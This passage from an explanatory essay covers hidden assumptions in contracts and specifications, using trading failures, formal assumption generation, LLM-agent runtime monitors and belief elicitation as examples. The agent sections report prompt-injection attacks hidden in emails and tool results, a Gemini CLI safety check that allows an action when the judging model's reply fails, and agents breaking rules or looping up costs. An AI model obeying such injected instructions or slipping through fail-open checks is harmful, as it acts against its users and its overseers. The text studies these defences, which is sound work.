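| A bug sends an order for 1,000 shares, and some sell at $90 | FAIL |
| The feed freezes, and shares sell at $60 | IDLE |
| The bug causes sales at $90, and the feed freezes half an hour later | FAIL, then IDLE |

The last row follows from the definition, under which a failed assumption takes priority over a violated guarantee. Someone who reads only a recorded session's final value could therefore miss the bug. In live use, ContrAgent would normally intervene at the first violation. It can also withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, but this cannot undo what the tool has already done.

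The hard part is observing every condition in the contract. ContrAgent can measure the time since an event, such as the agent's last request for a price. But a frozen feed may immediately return an old price, so a recent request does not prove that the price is current. ContrAgent can check for buyers only if some tool reports them.

The test results are good for the rules that ContrAgent can check. On SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, Xiao and colleagues compared four setups using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

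| Setup | Completed tasks that the rules allow | Blocked tasks that the rules forbid |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompted rules blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. In replays of recorded sessions from AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in emails and other tool results, ContrAgent cut the success rate of attacks on 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. A version with contracts learned from the attacks reached 1.7%, but on the same attacks it had learned from. In a third test, on 571 records of agents at work, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe.

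The fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, scores customer-service agents by whether they reach the right result. In 97% to 99% of the sessions it passed, Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. An agent can therefore get the right result while breaking a contract. The reverse is also possible, since the selling program can keep its contract and still get a terrible result.

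These tests mainly cover what the agent must do and cover little of what it needs from the world. In the refund example, the assumption is "true", which places no conditions on the environment.

### How other agent contracts treat the environment

Agent Behavioral Contracts, a framework by Bhardwaj (2026), drops the requirement that an agent always keep its contract. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), the framework combines preconditions, hard and soft invariants, governance policies and recovery mechanisms, and defines compliance in terms of probability. This makes sense for a language model, which may answer the same request differently each time. But such a probability, like the volatility estimates for the franc, describes only the regime it was measured in.

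*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* deals with the related problem of combining several agents without assuming that they fail independently. Suppose two agents each break their contracts on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If both fail whenever a shared price feed freezes, and only then, they fail together on one day in 100.

Some frameworks provide few ways to state conditions in the environment. In *Soteria* (2026), each tool has a precondition on its inputs, so the precondition can cover a fact about the market only if someone passes that fact in as an input. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) mainly aim to limit costs, after a case in which two agents stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill in eleven days. The seven parts of their contract cover inputs, outputs, skills, resources, time, success and termination, but not conditions in the outside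 world.

The contracts in Song's *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) cover the environment in more detail. They list the evidence an agent needs and how old it may be, for example 15 minutes. They also distinguish a search that found nothing from a search that failed. For the selling program, an empty list of bids could mean that there are no buyers or that the feed is down. If required evidence is missing or out of date, Song would have the agent stop or ask a person, and never substitute a default value. The method is plausible, but Song illustrates it with two case studies and has not tested it in a controlled experiment.

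### Constraints missing from the code

For an ordinary program that calls a language model, the model is part of the environment. Its answer may be wrong, unreadable or absent, and the surrounding code has to allow for this. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the code does this at 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a model.

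A missing check is hard to find because it leaves no trace in the code. Weng and colleagues had one AI agent describe the purpose of each call without copying the existing checks. A second agent, which never saw the code, used this description to work out which constraints the call needed. A third listed the constraints that the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments to check the work.

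Of the 2,699 constraints that the calls needed, 63% were not fully met. The code only partly covered 39%, and 15% were missing. Another 5% conflicted with what the code allowed, and 4% came too late or were too weak. Although 82% of the calls had checks both before and after them, only 5.3% met every constraint they needed, so the number of checks is a poor guide to whether they are the right ones.

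Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the code allows the action. The check therefore works only if the model gives a readable answer.

The researchers ruled out 83% of the gaps as security threats. They traced the most serious gaps to 60 faults and triggered 38 of them. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases, which is good evidence that the constraints mattered. The 63% figure is less certain, because other analysts might have drawn up different lists. The count of gaps also leaves out any assumption that neither the AI agents nor the reviewers thought of.

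### What a proof leaves open

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose the strictest form of enforcement. With each tool call, the agent must submit a mathematical proof that the call satisfies the contract in every case the model of the tools allows. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, but checking it is much easier. The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, as long as it cannot bypass the Airlock.

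The Airlock reasons about a record of the world, not the world itself. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add two conditions. Fidelity requires the record to remain a valid description of the world while the system runs. Adequacy requires that keeping the contract on a faithful record be enough for safety:

ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

Here ρ(w, s) means that the record s correctly describes the world w, C(s) means that the record complies with the contract, and Safe(w) means that the world is as the parties wanted. The formula has the same structure as Zave and Jackson's, with fidelity, ρ(w, s), serving as the facts about the world.

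Their example of a trading agent shows how little one may learn from a faithful record. A price record is correct if the data service reported that price at that time, whatever the price is now. A record of "$97 at 10:00:00" can therefore be accurate while the market is at $60.

To prove that a sale will bring at least $95, the selling program needs a limit on how fast the price can fall. Without one, it could not prove that any market order was safe, and the Airlock would refuse them all. This is an advantage over a contract that nobody checks, because the program cannot trade until the assumption is stated. If the designers add the $1-a-second limit to the model, the proofs succeed. But if the price then falls faster than that, the Airlock will still approve a sale at $60, because the proof is correct under the model's assumptions.

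Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording how the parties deal with each condition. They can prove it, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk or accept the risk. For the selling program, the list might look like this:

| Condition | How the parties might deal with it |
|---|---|
| 97 − 1 − 1 is at least 95 | Proof |
| Prices are no more than a second old | The data supplier takes responsibility |
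| The exchange follows the order's instructions | The exchange takes responsibility |
| Buyers want 100 shares within $1 of the best bid | Smaller orders reduce the risk, and the client accepts the rest |
| The best bid falls by at most $1 a second | A higher threshold reduces the risk, and the client accepts the rest |

The last two rows have no obvious owner because no one controls the market. A supplier that accepts responsibility can still fail, and compensation afterward is not the same as a guarantee. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems by computer, but they leave open how often agents could find the proofs in time and whether people would write contracts that match their intent.

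### What a blank assumption field reveals

The main objection to contracts is that they contain only what someone thought to write, so an assumption that nobody imagined stays hidden.

Xiao and colleagues' contracts caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded sessions in which agents had broken the rules. Correcting the most important measurement raised this by only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers attributed the remaining 25% to cases that no contract covered. In *ECM Contracts*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) wrote contracts for robot software from its published interfaces and tested them on failures that other people had documented. The contracts predicted 10 of 32 failures in one collection and 10 of 16 in another, so they missed more than half of the 48. The best existing checks predicted at most 19%. The contracts raised no false alarms on the combinations known to work.

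Defenders of contracts can reply that an empty assumption field is informative. Under Meyer's rule, a blank means "true", so a selling program with a blank field is supposed to get $95 a share in any market. A reviewer can see at once that this is wrong. The blank gives a tester a reason to try unusual values, such as a negative price in the margin formula at Interactive Brokers, although it doesn't identify the hidden assumption.

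This reply works only if people treat the blank as a serious claim. Sometimes "true" is correct, as with the $42 limit on refunds, which does not depend on the outside world. At other times the field is blank because nobody got around to filling it in, and a reader cannot tell the two cases apart. Song notes that an AI coding assistant fills each gap in its instructions with its own default, which nobody reviews until it fails. An organization could require designers to write "none" and give a reason instead of leaving the field blank.

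A partly filled field is harder to question than an empty one. The first contract for the selling program looked thorough because it listed fresh prices and enough buyers, but it left out sudden falls in price. Under the No Hidden Clauses rule, a partial list is also a claim that nothing else is needed. A check against the formal definition disproved that claim, but only because the set of possible histories included a sudden fall. If the designers had defined a price as a positive number, no check would have produced a negative one. The assumption that prices stay positive would have been in the definition of a price, where a reviewer is less likely to look than in the contract.

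Contracts therefore work best when someone outside the design team questions both the list and the definitions behind it. A 1995 study by Daniel Berry, which the University of Waterloo summarizes, found that projects benefit from including people who know nothing about the field. They ask the "stupid questions" that expose what the experts take for granted, and the experts answer them. A newcomer who asked why the required deposit on an oil contract fell along with the price might have found the flaw in the margin formula before April 20, 2020.

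## Finding assumptions that nobody wrote down

A newcomer might have asked the right question about the margin formula by luck, but algebra would also have exposed the flaw. Suppose the designers at Interactive Brokers had stated what the deposit was for, namely to cover whatever a customer loses by the time the position closes. For one contract bought at p dollars a barrel and closed at q, this means

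min(1,000p, 8,462.50) ≥ 1,000(p − q)

Solving for q gives

q ≥ max(0, p − 8.4625)

The closing price must be at least $9.81 for a contract bought at $18.27, and at least zero for one bought at $2.50. The algebra therefore implies that prices stay at or above zero, although nobody explicitly included that assumption.

This condition is the formula's weakest assumption, meaning the least demanding condition on the environment under which the system still meets its guarantee. The guarantee holds as long as the closing price doesn't fall below the limit. The algebra works only if someone states the guarantee first. If the designers had said only that the program should charge the lesser of two amounts, they would have had no condition on prices to derive.

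Software can do this kind of algebra. *Towards Explanation-based Distributed Goal Satisfaction* (Reinecke and Schupp, 2026) gives the example of a wind turbine behind another. The rear turbine's output is 8 × (1 − s) × 0.85, where 8 is the wind speed and s is the share of the wind the front turbine removes. It must produce at least 6 units, but at s = 0.3 it produces only 4.76. A solver calculates that s can be at most 2/17, about 12%. The rear turbine then sends this limit to the front one, which can adjust or refuse. A trading program can calculate a similar limit but has no other agent to send it to.

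### Working backward from the error

A system's needs often depend on what has already happened. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) shows how to compute the weakest assumption in such cases. In the paper's example, two programs use the same piece of data. Suppose it is the record of how many shares a customer holds. If both programs update it at once, one change may be lost. A lock, which only one program can hold at a time, is meant to prevent this. The first program always takes the lock before it updates the record. The designers want to know what the first program needs from the second, whose code they haven't seen.

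The second program can be in four situations:

| Situation | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| A: no lock, not updating | Take the lock (to B) or start updating (to D) |
| B: has the lock, not updating | Start updating (to C) or return the lock (to A) |
| C: has the lock, updating | Stop updating (to B) or return the lock (to D) |
| D: no lock, updating | Too late to be sure of avoiding the error |

The error occurs when both programs are updating. In D the error may not have occurred yet, but the first program can take the free lock and start updating at any moment, and the second program cannot prevent it. The algorithm works backward from the error, marking every situation from which the first program could cause it by its own moves. This rules out D and every move that leads to it. The behavior that remains is the weakest assumption, which is that the second program updates the record only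 while it holds the lock.

The algorithm can also report that the guarantee holds whatever the second program does, or that no second program could make it hold. The latter would happen if the first program sometimes updated the record without the lock.

The same method could have found the flaw on Knight Capital's eighth server. A flagged order would start Power Peg, and Power Peg would never stop, so any limit on the number of shares sold would hold only if no flagged order ever reached that server. But the model would have had to include Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. Engineers who modeled what they believed the server did would probably have left it out. A model built automatically from the installed code would have included it, but such models can become too large for model checking, the exhaustive search behind these methods. The search has to consider every combination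 of the components' states, and each added component multiplies the number of combinations.

Giannakopoulou and colleagues applied their method to software for an experimental Mars rover. The designers could not predict everything the rover would encounter, so they needed to know which conditions the software depended on.

### Learning an assumption by asking questions

Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) recall in *Learning to divide and conquer* that before such tools, engineers had to develop assumptions by hand, which was difficult. In *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) showed how to learn the assumption gradually without computing all of it. They used Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, which works out an unknown set of rules from the answers to two kinds of questions.

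The first kind of question is whether a particular sequence of moves is safe. In the lock example, "take the lock, start updating" is safe, but "start updating" alone and "take the lock, start updating, return the lock" are not. A model checker tests each sequence by simulating it with the first program.

Once L* has enough answers, it proposes a complete assumption for the checker to test. The checker first tests whether the first program is safe with every partner that satisfies the proposal. If not, the proposal is too weak, and the checker returns a sequence that the proposal should have excluded. If the proposal passes, the checker tests whether the actual second program satisfies it. If so, the system is safe. If not, either the second program causes an error or the proposal is too strict, and analyzing the failing sequence shows which.

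If the rules have n states and there are k possible moves, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals. It asks roughly kn² questions of the first kind, plus a smaller number that depends on the length of the failing sequences. The lock example has four moves and five states, which are situations A, B and C, one state for errors, and one for moves that the lock makes impossible, such as returning it twice. L* therefore makes at most four wrong proposals and asks on the order of 100 questions.

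The process often stops before it reaches the weakest assumption, because it only has to determine whether these two programs are safe together. This saves work, but the learned assumption may be stricter than necessary. If someone later replaces the second program, the new one could violate the assumption and still be safe with the first.

Reinecke and Schupp object that all such methods run during development and need an oracle that is "omniscient" about the other components. For a trading program, those components are the rest of the market. A checker can still compute how other traders must behave for the program to work, but without a model of those traders it cannot test whether they behave that way.

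### A neural network that steers an airplane

The same approach can work when one part of the system is too complicated to model. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental system that keeps an airplane on the center line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the line, and a controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 meters of the line and not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

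Nobody can list what the network will output for every possible image. The researchers therefore left out the camera and the network, allowed the estimates to be as wrong as possible, and computed which sequences of estimates would keep the plane safe.

The resulting assumption allows harmless mistakes. In the simplest version, the plane can be left of center, in the center or right of center, and heading left, right or straight ahead, which makes nine possible estimates. If the plane is actually right of center and heading right, three estimates are safe because the controller turns left for each of them: the correct one, "center, heading right" and "right of center, heading straight".

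Finer divisions of the taxiway make the computation more expensive:

| Position ranges | States in the model of controller and plane | States in the assumption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

Increasing the number of ranges from 51 to 101 makes the model about four times larger, but the computation takes 28 times as long. The assumptions stay small enough for a program to check while the plane moves.

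Such a check cannot use the plane's true position, since the plane needs the network to estimate it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a stricter assumption about the estimates alone, with a runtime check that stops the plane if the network violates it. In their model, this always kept the plane safe. They then used the network's error rates on 11,108 images to calculate how often the check would stop the plane. By their figures, the network recognizes a centered plane 96% of the time, but reports a plane that is too far left as centered 68% of the time. The chance of a stop approached 100% as the trip got longer, so the check guarantees safety partly by making long trips nearly impossible to complete. The chance rose more slowly for a more accurate network.

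Those error rates also depend on the lighting. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A test with equal numbers of both would give an accuracy of about 73%, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones. A volatility estimate that mixes two regimes has the same problem.

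Watson and colleagues measure error rates separately for each condition, which lets them calculate an upper limit on the chance of failure even if the light changes in an unknown order. But an expert first has to list the conditions and supply images of each, so the limit does not cover fog if nobody lists it.

The method produced useful conditions before the system was in service. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner was using them to help write requirements for the network. But these conditions apply only to the network's output and do not specify what kinds of weather or lighting would make the network violate them.

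### Specifications that no program can meet

Designers can look for missing assumptions before they have a program, using only its specification. Software treats the specification as a game between the program and the environment, which the program wins if it satisfies the rules and the environment wins if it prevents that. If the environment has a strategy that defeats every program, the specification is unrealizable, meaning no program can satisfy it, often because it leaves out an assumption.

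Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, based one example on a hardware specification that had been hard to analyze. In trading terms, it has two rules:

- The program must eventually fill every order, in some minute after the order arrives.
- It must not trade in the minute after a halt signal or in the minute after another trade.

The environment wins by sending a halt signal every minute. To make the specification achievable, the designers have to rule out this strategy, and they have several ways to do it:

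| Candidate assumption | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|
| There are never any halt signals | Yes, but it is much stronger than necessary |
| Each order is followed by a minute without a halt signal, counting the minute in which it arrives | No |
| Each order is followed by a minute without a halt signal, not counting the minute in which it arrives | Yes |

The second candidate looks reasonable but fails if a new order arrives in the same minute that the program fills an earlier one. Because it has just traded, the program has to wait a minute, and a permanent series of halts may begin before it can trade again. A person could easily miss this case, but the game analysis covers it automatically.

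Chatterjee and colleagues compute an assumption in two steps. They first forbid moves by the environment that would make the specification impossible to satisfy, even if the environment cooperated from then on. They then require the environment to make certain other moves again and again, such as leaving gaps between halts. The first step is fast once the software has built the game, but the game can be enormous. Finding the smallest set of requirements for the second step is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. They therefore accept a set from which no requirement can be removed, even if a smaller set exists.

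There may also be no single weakest assumption. Suppose a program must leave an order at either exchange A or exchange B until that exchange opens, and cannot move it. Assuming that A will open is enough, and so is assuming that B will. Assuming only that at least one of them will open is not enough, because the program would not know where to leave the order. The mathematics does not determine which exchange to rely on, so the designers have to choose.

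Some assumptions let a program satisfy its specification uselessly, by making the assumption false. If the designers assume that the program will eventually buy something, it can do this by never buying anything, without meeting any of its requirements. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) therefore gives special attention to "ensurable" assumptions, which the program cannot make false.

Wenchao Li, Lili Dworkin and Sanjit Seshia proposed a more interactive approach called assumption mining. A solver finds a winning strategy for the environment, and the software proposes an assumption from a library of common patterns that rules it out. The designers supply scenarios to guide the choice. The process repeats until the environment can no longer win. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) stresses that such assumptions have to be simple enough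 for the designers to understand and evaluate. This matters because the software cannot determine whether an assumption is true. If a specification requires a program to sell 6,000 shares at $95 or more within the hour, the solver will quickly find an environment without buyers, and the software may propose the assumption that there are always buyers. Adding that assumption makes the specification achievable, but the real market may still have no buyers. As *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) notes, a program built this way guarantees nothing when the assumption fails.

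### Patterns in recorded runs

Old systems often have no formal model or specification, but they leave records. Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, searches such records for invariants. It records the values of a program's variables during many runs and checks them against a list of simple patterns, such as "x is positive", "x never changes" or "x is less than y". It discards any pattern that a run contradicts and reports those remaining that are unlikely to be coincidences. In early tests, Daikon recovered conditions that a textbook author had written for short programs.

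Suppose the tool observes the margin formula for 1,000 days. The house margin is $8,462.50 throughout, and oil trades between $20 and $100. The tool could report these patterns:

- The price is above zero.
- The required margin is always $8,462.50.
- The required margin is less than the value of the contract.

All three are true of the record. But the tool cannot determine whether the first holds outside the sample, and the second misleadingly suggests that the formula always charges the full house margin. It charges less if oil falls below $8.46.

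Daikon's test for coincidences does not solve this problem. If positive and negative prices were equally likely each day, the chance of 1,000 positive prices in a row would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the pattern would easily pass the test. The pattern is real while the regime lasts, but the test only rules out random coin flips as its cause. It does not measure whether storage could run out at Cushing.

An invariant is also different from an assumption. "The price is above zero" was true of the oil market for decades, but it was an assumption only in programs that would fail if it stopped being true. The tool lists conditions that have always held, without identifying which ones the program depends on.

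Still, the list can be useful to a tester. For each pattern, the tester can enter a value that breaks it and see whether the program still behaves acceptably. In the margin formula, a negative price produces a negative deposit, which is clearly wrong. But a price of $2.50, which breaks the pattern "the price is at least $20", produces a plausible deposit of $2,500, so the tester would also have to know what the deposit is supposed to cover to judge whether it is right. The method needs only records and a copy of the program, but a long list contains many harmless patterns, and someone has to judge the results.

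### Questions for a design review

Reviewers can use knowledge that is in neither the code nor the records. Harel and colleagues suggest generating the review questions from the structure of the design, so that the questions do not depend on a clever reviewer being present.

If a design divides things into separate categories, the reviewers ask whether something could belong to two of them. A self-driving car might treat houses as fixed obstacles and trucks as road users, but a house being carried on a truck fits both categories. The reviewers also ask whether each fixed number is right in every case, and what happens halfway through each change from one state to another. Knight Capital's upgrade had such a halfway state, with new code on seven servers and old code on the eighth.

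Harel and colleagues also recommend looking at complaints that engineers closed because everything had worked as expected. The user expected something else, and the engineers' explanation may contain a condition that nobody told the user about.

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of states. A design with 100 states has 4,950 pairs to compare, so Harel and colleagues propose sampling the pairs or letting software choose the most suspicious ones.

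In a 2023 test of parts of this process, GPT-4 listed 13 assumptions behind the standard formulas for a pendulum, including a small angle and no friction. It left out the assumptions that the pivot stays fixed and that the pendulum swings in a single plane, but answered correctly when asked about them directly in a separate trial. Newer models would probably produce a more complete list, but the result supports asking specific questions ("Which points are fixed?") as well as a general one.

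These small demonstrations on familiar subjects do not show how many hidden assumptions a review would find in a real system before it failed, or how many false leads it would produce. A reviewer who already knows how a system failed, as with Knight's upgrade, can easily think of the question that would have exposed the flaw.

### Starting from the plan or from the loss

RAND, an American research organization, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. A team reads a plan and lists what has to be true for it to succeed. It then looks for assumptions that are "load-bearing" (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (events could plausibly make them fail). For each of these, the team chooses signposts (warning signs to watch for), shaping actions that make failure less likely, and hedging actions that prepare for it.

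The toy trading program's load-bearing assumption is that the stockpile agency will keep buying, and the agency's limited budget makes that assumption vulnerable. The agency's remaining cash is a signpost, and a cap on the program's losses is a hedge. The firm has no obvious shaping action, since a small trading firm can't fund a government agency. The list is useful only if someone on the team knows why prices have been recovering. A team that sees only the price chart would write "dips recover" and have no signpost except the price.

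Evidence for the method comes mainly from experience with real plans, so it is hard to tell how many assumptions the teams would have found without it.

In a reverse stress test, a firm starts with a loss that would ruin it and looks for events that could cause that loss, whereas in an ordinary stress test the firm calculates the loss from a chosen scenario, such as a 5% fall in a currency. British regulators began requiring reverse stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis.

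The currency broker FXCM could have calculated how far the euro would have to fall suddenly against the Swiss franc to use up the firm's spare capital. Its customers had about $1 billion in euro–franc positions and $80 million in deposits. The firm had roughly $50 million of capital to spare, judging by the shortfall that its customers' debts later caused. If the euro fell by a fraction x before anyone could sell, the customers would owe about (1,000x − 80) million dollars. Setting this equal to $50 million gives x = 0.13, a fall of 13%. The true limit was probably lower, because customers ended up owing $225 million, far more than this formula gives for the fall that occurred.

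In a reverse test, an analyst starts with a fall of 13% and looks for events that could move the franc that far in minutes. The obvious one is the end of the Swiss National Bank's floor. Such a fall looks impossible in the volatility figures from the years of the floor, but the test doesn't start from those figures. The calculation takes almost no effort and doesn't require an estimate of how likely the event is.

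A reverse test works backward from a bad outcome, like the algorithm in the lock example, but it still relies on people to imagine the causes, while the algorithm covers every path in its model. Managers can also dismiss the answer as far-fetched, as FXCM's chief executive, who believed that currencies don't move that much, might have done. The test finds only assumptions that matter for the chosen loss.

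### What bank supervisors expect

These methods help only if someone is responsible for using them. U.S. bank supervisors tried to assign that responsibility in 2011 with SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losses from incorrect or misused models. According to a summary in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the guidance called for documents detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand its limitations and key assumptions. It also called for a review of each model at least once a year and for "effective challenge", which means criticism from informed people who have no stake in the model and enough influence to change it.

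The supervisors replaced this guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge and still treats assessing and documenting assumptions as part of checking a model. It warns that several models may rely on the same assumption and fail together. But it drops the yearly minimum, and its section on documentation no longer mentions unfamiliar readers. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they may still act against unsafe practices.

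The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, as well as rule-based software that does not rely on statistical, economic or financial theory. Even if Interactive Brokers and Knight had been large banks, the definition would probably have excluded the filter that rejected negative oil prices and the code that misread Knight's flag. The margin formula is harder to classify because it is simple arithmetic but seems to rest on an assumption about how much a customer can lose. The volatility models that failed on the Swiss franc would clearly count as models.

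The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems. For now, if a large bank replaces a statistical trading model with a language-model agent, the guidance no longer covers the system's assumptions.

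## Recovering an agent's world model from its choices

To find a program's assumptions, a reviewer can usually read a formula, specification or plan. A language-model agent offers much less to read, because what it has learned about its environment is stored in billions of numbers that nobody wrote. But the reviewer can still look for its assumptions in its choices. Suppose a trader would rather bet that more than seven of the next ten price dips will recover than that seven or fewer will. That trader is acting as if dips usually recover, whatever the trader says about them.

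Belief elicitation means using an agent's choices, internal activations or answers to find out what it takes to be true. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea of inferring beliefs from bets into an algorithm. It proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an examiner who sees only the agent's choices can recover that model.

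### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment has a limited number of states and actions. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The full list of these probabilities is a world model in the narrow sense.

A goal-conditioned agent is one whose policy depends on the goal it is given. The simplest goal is to reach some state now, at the next time step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences to complete in order, or into alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot whose goal is either to repair a machine through a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

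The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and the failure rate δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. An agent can therefore have a low δ and still fail often, if the task is so hard that even the best possible agent often fails.

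### How the questions work

Suppose an agent trades in a simulated market where 80% of dips recover after it buys. An examiner who doesn't know this figure offers the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Press the left button, then buy in ten dips, of which at most k recover.
- Press the right button, then buy in ten dips, of which more than k recover.

Any two of the agent's ordinary actions can serve as the buttons. The agent cannot influence how many dips recover, so its only decision is which button to press.

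| k | Chance that at most k recover | Chance that more than k recover | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | Right |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | Right |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | Left |

As the examiner raises k, a perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 8. Dividing 8 by the ten purchases gives an estimate of 0.8.

A less reliable agent may switch at the wrong point, but its failure rate limits how far off the switch can be. With δ = 0.5, the agent can still press the right button at k = 8, since 38% is more than half of 62%. It cannot press the left button at k = 7, since 32% is less than half of 68%. The estimate is then either 0.8 or 0.9.

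The examiner needs to see only the first action, so it doesn't have to wait for ten dips. Repeating the questions for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

### The error bound and rare events

Theorem 1 limits the error of the estimate P̂ for any agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

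Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the button adds one, so 25 attempts give a goal of depth 51. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45.

| True probability | Largest possible error | Error as a share of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 210% |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 670% |

Longer goals reduce the error and can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 meets the same limits at a depth of 451. But estimating the probability of a rare event takes far longer goals than estimating that of a common one. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the true value takes a depth of about 225 when the true probability is 0.5 and about 22,000 when it is 0.01.

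These are worst cases, but the method does badly on rare events even with a perfect agent. If an event has a 1% chance, the probability that it never happens in 25 attempts is 0.99²⁵, or 78%, so the agent bets on "at most zero" and the method estimates the event's probability as zero. An agent that had never learned that the event was possible would make the same bet. With 25 attempts, the method cannot distinguish any probability below about 2.7% from zero.

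The guarantee is therefore weakest for the rare events involved in regime breaks. The toy program's 1,000 quiet days were compatible with a 0.3% daily chance of a break. These questions would need at least 231 attempts, or a depth of 463, to distinguish an agent that allowed for that chance from one that ignored it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that, at any limited depth, there can be rare transitions that a competent agent need not have learned.

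### Agents that look only one step ahead

Theorem 2 covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, where the goal is to reach some state on the next step. A perfect agent of this kind needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If it prefers action A to action B, the examiner learns that A is at least as likely to work as B, but both might work 1% of the time, or both 99%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can do better, so such an agent's choices put no limit on any single probability.

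The depth-51 questions avoid the problem because they are about how often something happens over many attempts. An agent can answer them well only if it has information about that frequency.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

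| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The method worked better than the theorem guarantees. At every depth and amount of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. The average error was still low for well-trained agents.

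In the table, raising the depth from 50 to 600 hardly reduced the error for agents with 500 training steps. Those agents had seen each state-action pair only about five times, so most of the remaining error probably came from their own misjudgment of the environment rather than from faults in the measurement. This is encouraging for examiners looking for hidden assumptions, because they want to find where the agent is wrong.

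But these agents made their choices by planning with an explicit model. Although the algorithm had no access to that model, the test shows only that it can recover a model from an agent that certainly has one. The test did not include a language model. The averages also do not show how well the method did on rare transitions.

### A world whose rules never change

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. A regime break violates the last condition. A question about 25 attempts makes sense only if all 25 take place under the same rules. Real breaks often violate the second condition too. For example, a bankrupt firm cannot go back to trading.

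An examiner can avoid part of this problem by making the regime part of the state. The toy market would then have one state for "dip, with the stockpile agency buying" and another for "dip, without the agency". The rules stay fixed, and the agency's departure becomes an ordinary transition from one state to the other. That transition is rare, however, so the estimate of its probability will be poor. For this to work, the agency would also have to return at some point, and the agent would have to see whether the agency was buying.

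Someone must also think to include the agency, because the examiner's list of states, like a contract, contains only what its writers thought of.

### Agents with limited sight or random choices

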